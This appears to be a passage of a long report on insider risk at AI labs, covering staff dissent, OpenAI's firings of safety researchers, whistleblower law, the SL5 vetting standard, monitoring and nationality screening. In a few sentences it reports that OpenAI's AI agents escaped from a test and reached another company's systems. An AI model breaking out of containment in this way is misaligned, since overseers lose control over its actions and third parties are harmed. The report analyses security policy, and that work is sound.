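If many people took his advice, the effect on security would be hard to predict. The labs would have fewer employees who might leak documents for reasons of conscience, but they would also lose many of the people most likely to object when a colleague or executive does something reckless. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin wants some of those people to stay and object loudly. He thinks companies listen partly because they fear that good people will refuse to work for them.

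Benton (2026) describes another option in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He moved to METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' models for safety. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, so he didn't present his departure as a complaint about Anthropic alone.

### Is disagreement a security risk?

Coxon, Robinson and Benton gave up their access when they resigned and published their reasons, unlike malicious insiders, who need to keep their access and hide their intentions. The three still remember confidential information, but so does every engineer who leaves quietly for a competitor.

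Disagreement is also too common to be a useful warning sign. Suppose five of the 1,300 people who signed the July letter were planning to leak secrets. A lab that investigated every signatory it employed would be wrong more than 99% of the time, and would discourage the innocent ones from voicing their opinions.

Someone who thinks humanity's survival is at stake may regard a confidentiality agreement as trivial. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that the company was looking for the source of a September article about a new model whose design made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected the three of passing design details to an outside safety researcher, partly through disappearing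 messages, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

The fired researchers deny breaking any rules. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company itself had brought in to investigate a serious incident, and that talking to METR was his job. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers fear that the company's statements about the case have discouraged others from disagreeing openly. OpenAI replied that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports.

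OpenAI says its investigation found more than the researchers' letter describes, but it hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. If the company is right, people who cared about safety decided for themselves which secrets to share with outsiders. If the researchers are right, the company treated ordinary cooperation with safety experts as a leak. In either case, the staff were evidently less clear than the security team about what they were allowed to share, and a lab can fix that without changing anyone's views on AI.

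Disagreement can also protect a lab. Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information* cites a 29 September *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned executives about weak security and monitoring before some of the company's AI agents escaped from a test. The warnings alone weren't enough to prevent the escape. Disagreement is probably a safeguard when staff have an approved way to express it and managers act on it, but a risk when a committed person concludes that no approved way will work.

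### What companies promise about speaking up

Some labs have made written promises about this in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), published by the non-profit SaferAI in December 2025, scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the practice, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 75% or more for a thorough one. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

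Three of the criteria concern culture. One is whether leaders commit to managing risk. Anthropic, xAI, Amazon and G42 (a company from the United Arab Emirates) each scored 50%, while Meta and Google DeepMind scored 10%.

Another criterion is whether the company makes attention to risk part of daily work. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. The chip maker NVIDIA did best, with 75%, for promising safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic scored 50% for its compulsory security training. xAI also scored 50%, which seems generous, for saying that it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

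Anthropic and G42 scored 90% on willingness to speak up, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. Anthropic promised to protect staff who reported breaches of its policy from retaliation, to let them report anonymously, and to send complaints about the executive in charge of the policy to the board. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but included no promise to protect people who used it. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

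These scores measure published commitments, and daily practice may be better or worse. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the report its framework had promised. Conversely, a lab where everyone argues freely would score zero if it never wrote this down. The assessment discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's high marks deserve some caution. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it replaced in February 2026.

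### Which conditions match known risk factors?

The clearest match is the constant movement of staff between competitors. Turnover figures show that AI specialists often move to direct rivals. Former employees committed most of the sabotage in the Secret Service study, and Ding and Li both allegedly took files while planning to move to a new job or business. Reorganisations and changes of leadership also match stressors on Shaw's list, though he treats those stressors as hypotheses.

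Anthropic's rapid hiring is well documented, but its link to insider harm is partly conjecture. The British study of insider cases found superficial checks on recruits. A company that grows more than fivefold in 21 months could easily skimp on vetting too, though nobody has shown that Anthropic did.

There is good reason to think that exhausted lab staff would be careless, since remote workers broke more security rules on stressful days and overloaded doctors made more serious errors. But the evidence that lab staff are exhausted consists of remarks about sprints and crunch time. Similarly, factory workers stole more when managers cut their pay without a proper explanation, but there is no public evidence that newer lab staff resent their richer colleagues.

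Fear of catastrophe has no good parallel in the older research. Manning and Snowden objected to what their employers were doing, but two people are a poor basis for predicting how thousands of AI researchers will behave. The fear could make a lab more secure, because a researcher who thinks a model could kill millions of people in the wrong hands has a strong reason to protect its weights from thieves. But the same fear gives her an equally strong reason to tell outsiders if she believes her lab is hiding a danger.

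## Do staff speak up about risks, and does it help?

An employee who sees a danger can usually tell somebody at work before she tells outsiders. She might be worried about a colleague who has started acting strangely, her own drinking, or a server that half the company can read. Reporting any of these could prevent harm, but she may have good reasons to stay quiet.

### Reporting a colleague

In most insider incidents, especially malicious ones, somebody in the organisation had already noticed something worrying. Either nobody reported it, or the people who received the report mishandled it.

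Such signs are often ambiguous. A colleague who slurs his words and sways may be drunk, or he may be diabetic and need sugar. An engineer who tries to open another team's files may be trying to steal them, or she may want to see how her work fits with theirs. Most witnesses assume the innocent explanation, and they are usually right.

Even people who suspect a serious problem often say nothing, out of loyalty or fear, or because they don't know whom to tell or what would happen next.

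Having several witnesses helps less when each assumes that somebody else has already reported the problem. Suppose five people notice that an engineer has begun copying files at night, and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If that assumption cuts each person's chance to 5%, the group's chance falls to about 23%.

People also overestimate how willing they are to report misconduct. Goodwin and colleagues (2020) describe a university study set in a simulated organisation. Only 20% of the participants who had said they would report sexual harassment did so when they saw it, although they only had to click on a link. Harassment in a simulation differs greatly from espionage in a real office, so the exact figure may not carry over. But a lab should be sceptical of a survey in which nine out of ten employees promise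 to report a suspicious colleague. It could learn more from a drill in which an engineer asks teammates for their passwords and the security team counts how many report the request.

Psychological safety may make people who say they would report a problem more likely to do so. Ferrere and colleagues (2022) found that employees who felt psychologically safer were significantly more likely to report unethical behaviour they had seen at work. However, reporting may itself explain part of this link, since people whose earlier reports went well have reason to feel safe.

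Researchers offer plenty of advice on designing a reporting scheme, but little of it has been tested against real incidents. Nelson and colleagues (2019), among others, recommend a clear procedure that poses no risk to the person reporting and does not start from punishment. A short list of what to report may work better than a long one. Training should include practice as well as slides. For example, an instructor can go through a real case and pause at several points to ask the class who knows what at that stage and what they would do.

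The response to a report probably matters most, because colleagues will hear about it. A group that includes someone from HR and a psychologist as well as security staff should quickly decide whether there is an immediate danger, a person who needs help, or nothing wrong. The group needs that mix because most of the people reported will be careless or unhappy rather than malicious. If there is nothing wrong, it should clear the person's record straight away, because an engineer who finds out that she spent six months on a list of suspects for once opening the wrong folder will not encourage anyone to report again.

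### Asking for help

Employees in trouble could also report themselves. They know about their gambling debts or panic attacks long before their colleagues do. If they tell their employer early, the employer can lighten their workload, get them treatment and, if necessary, temporarily move them away from sensitive systems.

About a quarter of adults have clinical levels of anxiety or depression at some point in their lives, or roughly 1,250 people in a lab with 5,000 staff. These common conditions pose almost no security risk. A few rarer ones, such as psychotic disorders, can impair judgement enough to pose a risk, but treatment often reduces it.

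People with security clearances worry that if they see a therapist, they will lose their access, and with it their job. This fear seems exaggerated. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (2022), which vets people for American clearances, reports that only five in every 100,000 people have a clearance refused or revoked solely because of a psychological issue.

Because of the word "solely", the figure excludes people who lost a clearance over depression combined with debt, and people who kept their clearance but spent months off sensitive work while officials reviewed their case. It also excludes people who were too afraid to seek treatment. Their fear is therefore not irrational, but it can do more damage than the condition. An untreated illness may get worse. Somebody who hides treatment on a vetting form has lied about something harmless, and that lie could end their career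 or give a blackmailer something to use against them.

In surveys that Coe and colleagues described in 2021, more than 70% of employers said they supported their employees' mental health adequately, but only 27% of their employees agreed.

AI labs don't publish anything like the clearance figure, so a researcher deciding whether to disclose a breakdown has to rely on gossip. A large lab could tell its staff each year how many people changed duties after asking for help and how many later got their access back. It can't honestly promise that illness will never affect anyone's access. But if, say, 28 of the 30 people who stepped back last year returned to their old work, the next person would have much less reason to fear asking for help.

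### Years of warnings at OpenAI

The fullest public record of staff warning a lab about its own security concerns OpenAI. According to a November 2026 Reuters article carried by NDTV, before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, some employees were complaining to senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive technical information fairly easily.

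The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024) recounts how a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff about the breach at a meeting that April, but didn't announce it publicly because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The public found out 15 months later, when two people described the breach to the *New York Times*.

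Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked at OpenAI on keeping future AI systems from causing serious harm, wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the breach, he sent the memo to board members. OpenAI fired him in April 2024.

Aschenbrenner told his side to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that June. He said that HR had formally warned him for taking his concerns to the board, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, and had called the memo "racist" and "unconstructive", according to Futurism. Before his dismissal, the company questioned him about his views on safety, his team's loyalty and his actions during "the board events", apparently the board's brief removal of chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023.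 The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, concluded that OpenAI treated any raising of concerns as a threat.

OpenAI said it fired Aschenbrenner over a leak. He had shown three outside researchers a brainstorming document he wrote about the safety and security measures that more advanced AI would require, and had asked for their feedback. "That's the leak," he said in a passage that NDTV quotes. OpenAI said the document contained sensitive information, which he denies. He also said the company had told him that his memo to the board was a reason for firing him. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation".

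Both sides agree that he showed a document to outsiders, but they disagree about whether it was sensitive and whether the memo counted against him. Nobody outside the company can settle either point without seeing the document and the HR file. OpenAI's statement addressed the dismissal but not the earlier warning from HR. If HR warned him as he describes, that probably discouraged his colleagues more than the dismissal did, because he was punished for using an internal channel. Colleagues could avoid showing documents to outsiders, but they couldn't take a concern to the board without risking the same punishment.

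The episode also resembles OpenAI's dismissal of three more safety researchers in October 2026. In both cases, people who worked on safety thought they were allowed to discuss something with outside experts, and the company disagreed. Aschenbrenner himself wanted more secrecy. He told Patel that nobody had really told AI researchers that their work mattered to national security and asked them not to talk about the secrets at parties.

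### Did OpenAI act on the warnings?

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices made specific complaints to Reuters. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the workings of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own job. The company had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of the five said that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the closed environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes weren't always checked.

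Some staff who raised such concerns were left thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so tense.

OpenAI disputes much of this. It says that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain model weights. It now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also says that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. In 2024, Matt Knight, then its head of security, told the *New York Times* that this investment had started years before ChatGPT.

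At least one warning proved accurate. In July 2026, security researchers at Hacktron AI broke into employees' accounts and reached the shared repository. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and got into another company's systems. In August, a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to work on security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters's sources.

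Going by these dates, two embarrassing incidents appear to have prompted, within weeks, changes that employees had requested for years. The employees' warnings may still have led OpenAI to restrict access to some research earlier, and they would have helped the reassigned engineers decide where to start. Reuters was also unlikely to hear about complaints that worked, because an engineer who reports an exposed folder and sees it secured the next day has no reason to call a journalist about it.

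A lab can make warnings harder to lose by recording each one, along with the date and who has to answer it. If the answer is no, that person should write down why and when the company will reconsider. They also need some independence from the people trying to ship the next model. Few labs have promised that much. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies they assessed gave internal auditors no role in their published safety frameworks, and only Anthropic described an executive in charge of risk in any detail.

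### Whistleblowing and leaking

An employee whose concern goes unanswered may take it outside the company. Telling a person or body with the authority to investigate, such as a regulator, is whistleblowing, while giving confidential information to someone with no right to it is leaking, however good the reasons. People often use the words interchangeably. For example, the trade publication MeriTalk described a proposed whistleblower law as protecting employees who "leak" security lapses to the government. The difference matters a lot to a lab because a regulator can investigate a weakness without publishing it, while a journalist's readers include people who might exploit it.

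For years, OpenAI discouraged staff from speaking up. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who was leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the terms.

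An agreement not to criticise the company does little for security. A confidentiality agreement already forbids former employees to reveal how a model works. The non-disparagement agreement adds protection for the company's reputation, so a lab can drop it without exposing any secrets. Dropping it may even improve security, because people who aren't sure what they have signed may also keep quiet with the government. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by the office of Chuck Grassley, the Republican senator behind the bill, makes this complaint about AI companies' severance terms.

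In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes and other violations, while many of the dangers they feared were legal.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said that the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection, treat the firing as part of a pattern. Although the facts are disputed, they are right that other staff who see such a dismissal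 can't tell which explanation is true, and may decide not to risk speaking up.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. A lab whose framework promises not to punish people who speak up might therefore be fined for doing so, though Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

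SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but according to Sayidali and colleagues, a safety warning qualifies only if the danger is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who finds that any contractor can read the lab's training methods would struggle to show that this could cause harm on that scale.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect current and former staff and independent contractors who report a security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal advanced AI technology. It would also cover reports of violations of federal law and of failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The person reporting would need only a reasonable belief that the problem exists.

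An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if the Secretary had not made a final decision after 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and damages. No contract could take these rights away, and the company couldn't force her into private arbitration first.

The bill takes its burden of proof from a law that protects aviation workers. Under that law, an employee has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This rule could decide a case like the safety executive's, where each side has a plausible story.

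The protection depends on whom the employee tells. The table applies the bill's wording to some typical disclosures.

| What the employee does | Would the federal bill protect her? |
|---|---|
| Sends her manager a memo about weak security | Yes |
| Sends the same memo to a board member | Probably, if a director counts as "working for the employer" |
| Reports the weakness to a regulator, the police or a member of Congress | Yes, if she acts lawfully |
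| Shows an internal document to an outside researcher | No |
| Gives the document to a journalist | No |
| Takes files to a competitor | No |

If the bill had been law in 2024, it would probably have covered Aschenbrenner's memo to the board, but it would not have covered the document he showed to three researchers. OpenAI might then have had to prove to a jury that it fired him for the document alone.

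The whistleblower bill still isn't law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties, and in June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September he tried to pass the original by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Congress had also not finished the defence bill by 17 November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described its future as uncertain. If neither bill passes before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the proposal in the next one.

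A House proposal would replace the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and one of its sponsors hoped for a vote in December. It isn't clear what would happen to the whistleblower protection in California's SB 53. Anthropic also wants some federal rules to override state ones, but its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that its draft bill would let states keep their whistleblower laws. thezvi quotes his statement and criticises the rest of the draft in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

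### Do protected channels prevent leaks?

Supporters of whistleblower protection often argue that it improves security, because people who can report a problem safely have less reason to go to the press. Nobody seems to have tested this at AI labs.

OpenAI's history fits the argument. Employees complained to managers and then to the board for years before anyone described the shared code repository to Reuters, and that description could help an attacker. If OpenAI had dealt with the complaints by 2024, there might have been nothing left to describe. But this is one company, and nobody can know whether the same people would have talked anyway.

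An anonymous guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, shows what people may do when they don't trust any channel. It advises those who hold sensitive information about an AI lab and fear the company's reaction to give a complete, unencrypted copy to their lawyer's firm. It also advises them to give an encrypted archive to some trusted contacts and the password to others, so that the information can't disappear with one person. This makes sense for somebody who feels threatened, but it creates a serious security risk for the lab, whose secrets may now sit in a small law firm's email and on several friends' laptops, none of which it can monitor. A spy could break into the law firm alone, or steal the archive from one friend and the password from another. Nobody knows how many people have followed the advice.

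A protected channel would help most with people who leak because nobody listened, and less with people who were heard but didn't like the answer. Suppose a researcher reports that a model is too dangerous to release, and her lab investigates properly and disagrees. If she is still certain, she has nothing more to gain from the internal channel. If she could go to an outside regulator, she would have another option before calling a journalist, so a lab has a practical reason to support a law that gives staff this option, even if it might otherwise resent the law. Some people also want a public debate, as Manning said she did, and a confidential channel can't provide that.

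Researchers could test the claim by comparing leaks at several labs before and after each one introduced a protected channel. They would have to count leaks that became public, such as through news stories, because a lab that improves its channels may also get better at detecting leaks. Even then, a dramatic model launch or a boardroom fight would lead to more stories that year, regardless of the channels.

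### Can a thief pose as a whistleblower?

Security staff reasonably worry that if the law protects people who collect evidence, a thief can claim that he was collecting evidence. An engineer caught with 4,000 files on a private drive might say he was about to send them to Congress. Someone who expects to be fired for poor work could also file a report first, so that the dismissal looks like retaliation.

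The federal bill limits this in two ways. It protects only lawful disclosures to the listed recipients, so it would not protect a person who passed files to a rival or a foreign government. It also covers only how an employer treats its staff and contractors, and offers no defence against a criminal charge. None of the public cases at AI labs involves a thief known to have used this excuse.

But the bill doesn't settle how much a genuine whistleblower may copy. If she sends a regulator 20 pages and keeps 2,000 at home in case she needs them later, a court would have to decide whether keeping them was lawful. Honest reports can also expose secrets, because the bill lets her write to any member of Congress, whose staff may have no secure way to store the details of a training method. An algorithmic secret can fit into a couple of lines, so a careless report about a weakness could do as much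 damage as the weakness itself.

Labs could remove much of the need for employees to copy files as evidence. An employee who reports a problem could list the relevant files, and the lab could promise to preserve them unchanged where an independent person, such as an outside lawyer or a board member, can read them. She would then not need her own copies to prove that the evidence had existed. An engineer who had copied 4,000 files to his own drive would also find it much harder to explain why he hadn't sent a list instead.

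## Can a lab tighten security without losing its staff's trust?

A lab can give staff a safe way to report problems without losing much secrecy. Vetting, monitoring and limits on access are harder to reconcile with trust, because they treat every employee as a potential thief. Labs are introducing more of these controls, and a draft standard shows how far labs may eventually take them.

### Five levels of staff access

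*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for security level 5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It gives every job in a lab one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. The task force that produced the draft wants labs to be able to reach security level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though that doesn't mean they endorse it, and no lab has to follow it.

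| Staff level | Checks and monitoring | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background questionnaire, periodic criminal record checks, account audits | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Same questionnaire, closer monitoring | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the person and their referees | Also gives notice of travel and accepts two-person approval |
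| SenL-5 | Same interviews, intensive monitoring of work on protected systems | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

The draft would have all staff, even those at SenL-1, fill in a questionnaire modelled on the US security clearance form. The lab would then repeat its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. The US government used to recheck people with Top Secret clearances every five years, so a lab would recheck SenL-1 staff, such as receptionists, more than three times as often.

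The strictest rules apply to "Red Zones", the rooms from which staff can reach the protected network. These rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Only SenL-5 staff can enter without an escort, and the lab logs everything an escorted visitor does. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must approve operations on the weights.

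The draft presents SenL-5 as a level for a few custodians, but everyday research on the protected network also takes place in Red Zones. A lab with 300 researchers on that network would have to put all of them through the most intrusive checks or have a custodian accompany them all day.

The rules would also slow research. In the inner area that holds the weights, nobody could write and run code interactively, because staff would have to test and sign every program first. This would hinder some safety research, because researchers who examine a model's internal workings, for instance to find out whether it is deceptive, need direct access to the weights.

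Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service, and think labs may need the government's help through classified contracts, shared information or a new law. They also say they don't know what checks would be equivalent for non-US citizens, or how much monitoring the privacy laws of California and Illinois allow. They leave the criteria for granting access to a companion document. Their draft lets a lab suspend someone's access when warning signs appear, but it has no rules about workloads, grievances or whether the person keeps their pay.

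Labs may not have long to resolve these questions. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that without a change of course, AI will probably automate AI research before any lab reaches level 5.

### Training and access at OpenAI

The labs' current measures are much milder. Besides the playground scenario, OpenAI's counter-espionage training warns staff that spies may offer them money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them, according to Mint. In one story from the training, foreign spies in Russia sent a blonde woman with champagne to an American diplomat's hotel room, then a red-haired woman when he turned the first away, and then a young man. OpenAI also tells staff to use screen privacy filters when working on public transport, and often repeats such advice on Slack.

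This training probably does little harm to trust, because it treats employees as targets rather than suspects. It's less clear that it does much good, since OpenAI hasn't published any results and the large trial at a Californian health system found that training against fake emails barely helped.

Limits on access affect people's work more directly. The size and complexity of OpenAI's shared code repository used to give it some protection, because an intruder would struggle to find anything, but AI agents can now search that much material. According to NDTV, OpenAI has restricted access to sensitive work, but there is no public figure for how many employees lost access.

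Both OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to preserve an open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. Many of their researchers come from universities, where people talk freely about unfinished work. But as the models have improved, some OpenAI employees have become worried about this openness, and they were among those who complained to management for years. A lab can lose its staff's trust by protecting their work too little as well as by monitoring them too much.

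Reports differ on how large OpenAI's move of engineers to security was. Reuters' source spoke of a quarter of the company's "production engineers". India TV's *OpenAI partners with Cathedral to find security flaws* calls them "product engineers", while TechRadar's *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* says that OpenAI asked a quarter of its developers to set aside some time to find and fix weaknesses. TechRadar's version sounds like a temporary exercise, and OpenAI called its next effort, announced on 2 November, a "security sprint". It will run the sprint with Cathedral Systems, a startup that had said a few days before the announcement that it had hacked Anthropic.

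### How controls can backfire

Catrantzos's experts warned that staff who feel spied on make a game of evading the surveillance. A survey published in 2021 by CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security and privacy institute, found similar worries among insider risk professionals from the same group that Moore and colleagues had surveyed. Many were concerned that relying too heavily on rules and monitoring could infringe employees' rights, slow their work, undermine their trust and drive good people away.

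The survey respondents had little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of their own programmes, so their concern deserves some weight. But the survey was exploratory, and it recorded what they feared rather than how many people had resigned. They also said they struggled to get departments to share information. A programme that can't get personnel records from HR may rely on computer logs, which record that an engineer downloaded 400 files but not that her manager had asked for them.

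Research on workplaces in general links monitoring to slightly worse outcomes. A meta-analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found that electronic monitoring had a correlation of −0.10 with job satisfaction, 0.11 with stress and 0.09 with counterproductive work behaviour, and almost none with job performance. These correlations are too weak to suggest that monitoring ruins a workplace. In some of the samples, employers may have introduced monitoring because staff were already misbehaving.

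*Stripped of Agency* (Thiel et al., 2023) tested whether surveillance causes employees to cheat. The researchers gave about 200 American employees a series of tasks with an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers suggest that people who feel watched feel less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought they were treated fairly.

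Cheating on a short task is very different from stealing model weights, and monitoring at a lab can prevent theft as well as change how people feel. A system that blocks a two-terabyte transfer works even on an engineer who resents it. Monitoring is most likely to backfire where it can't prevent a leak, such as when a lab reads its researchers' messages hoping to catch someone who will pass on an idea in conversation.

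Help Net Security's *Insider risk management needs a human strategy* warns that too much monitoring without context can drive good people away and so increase risk. The article is trade-press opinion and gives no figures, but its warning matters more for an AI lab than for most employers. If a researcher leaves for a competitor because she is tired of asking permission to open files, she takes every method she remembers with her, and the lab may lose more secrets that way than if it had let her open the files.

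Some security professionals hope that gentler language will help. The *IRiSS Final Report* (2021) from ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, quotes Charlie Phalen, a former director of security at the CIA. He was glad that people were starting to say "insider risk" instead of "insider threat", mostly because it "avoids unnecessarily alienating the workforce". The new term may make a first meeting with the security team less unpleasant, but after that staff are likely to judge the programme by what the team reads and what it does with the information.

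### Suspicion by nationality

Controls can be especially damaging when they single people out for something they can't change. The leading labs employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's best AI talent. Mint reports that some Trump administration officials consider it a national security vulnerability for AI companies to employ Chinese nationals, and allege that some of those employees share secrets with Beijing.

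On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that Anthropic couldn't screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the order on 30 June. Officials had reportedly also considered barring foreign employees at all American labs from the most capable models, but left the idea out of an executive order after the industry objected.

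A ban like that would affect a large share of the people who build these models. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were born or educated abroad. Some are American citizens, so the share of foreign nationals is lower.

A person's nationality can be relevant, since a government can threaten relatives who live under its control. But the more than 200 convicted spies in PERSEREC's collection are all Americans, so a citizenship check wouldn't have stopped any of them. Suspicion can also deprive a lab of the warnings it needs most. Suppose Chinese officials visit a researcher's parents and ask about his job. He may tell the security team the same day if he expects sympathy. But if he expects to lose his access, he may say nothing, and the officials can then threaten to reveal that he kept the visit secret.

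Just Security recommends vetting people by what they can access and how they behave. In some cases, American rules on military technology already let employers screen staff for "substantive contacts" with certain countries instead of excluding everyone from a particular country. Such contacts include regular travel there, business interests and continuing contact with government agents. At an AI lab, most employees would need only a check against official lists. Those who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the most thorough vetting.

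Nationality would still matter for some work. Chinese nationals need individual licences for certain controlled technology, and the American government's policy is to refuse them licences for technical data about weapons. A lab might therefore have to keep a Chinese researcher out of some weapons-related tests however well she has behaved. It could at least tell her that this is a legal requirement and doesn't reflect any doubt about her. The article also recommends that labs log employees' prompts to internal models and the outputs, because a model can produce controlled information on demand. These logs could contain a lot about employees' private lives if staff also ask the models about their health or marriages.

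Vetting also conflicts with the fairness protections in California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. An employer that commissions certain background reports must tell the person being checked what the reports cover, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons, who works for a group that counters economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company shouldn't show a counterintelligence assessment to the candidate.

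Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information to itself and give the lab only a recommendation. Under a presidential memorandum issued in June 2026, federal agencies may already offer AI companies help with vetting. Withholding the information could protect the government's sources, but an engineer who learns only that the government advised against her can't point out that it has confused her with someone of the same name. A fairer version would let an independent reviewer with a security clearance see the evidence and question it on her behalf.

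### One spy in 100,000

Monitoring has the same weakness as psychological reviews: spies are so rare that most of the people it flags will be innocent. PERSEREC counted about 200 convicted spies among more than 20 million people with clearances, or roughly one in 100,000. Imagine a test that catches every spy and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. If the government used it on 100,000 people with clearances, one of whom was a spy, the number of innocent people it flagged would be:

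99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Anyone the test flagged would have about a one in 1,000 chance of being the spy. Nobody has published evidence of a test this accurate, and a real one would also miss some spies.

The rate of spying may be higher at an AI lab, because PERSEREC counted only convicted spies and foreign intelligence services may now be targeting the labs more heavily. If one in every 1,000 employees were a spy, a lab with 5,000 staff would have five, and the same test would flag all of them along with about 50 innocent people. One in 11 of those flagged would be a spy, which would justify a discreet inquiry into each of them but not an assumption of guilt.

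AI makes it cheap to monitor everybody constantly, which multiplies false alarms. If a system assesses each employee once a week and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an innocent person each time, it will flag about 41% of innocent staff at least once a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). This assumes false alarms are independent. In practice, the system would probably flag the same people repeatedly, such as researchers who work at night or whose jobs involve moving large files.

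A second check can clear most of these people if it uses different information. A second test with the same 1% error rate would wrongly flag only about ten of the 1,000 innocent people if its mistakes were unrelated to the first test's, but two AI systems that read the same logs will tend to make the same mistakes. A short conversation with someone who knows the project may be more useful, because that person can say whether the engineer had a reason to copy the files.

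Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI examines almost all of the company's initial security alerts before a human does, while people remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact. He advises other companies to start with a system that can only read past alerts and recommend what to do. Later, they can let it close some narrowly defined false alarms on its own.

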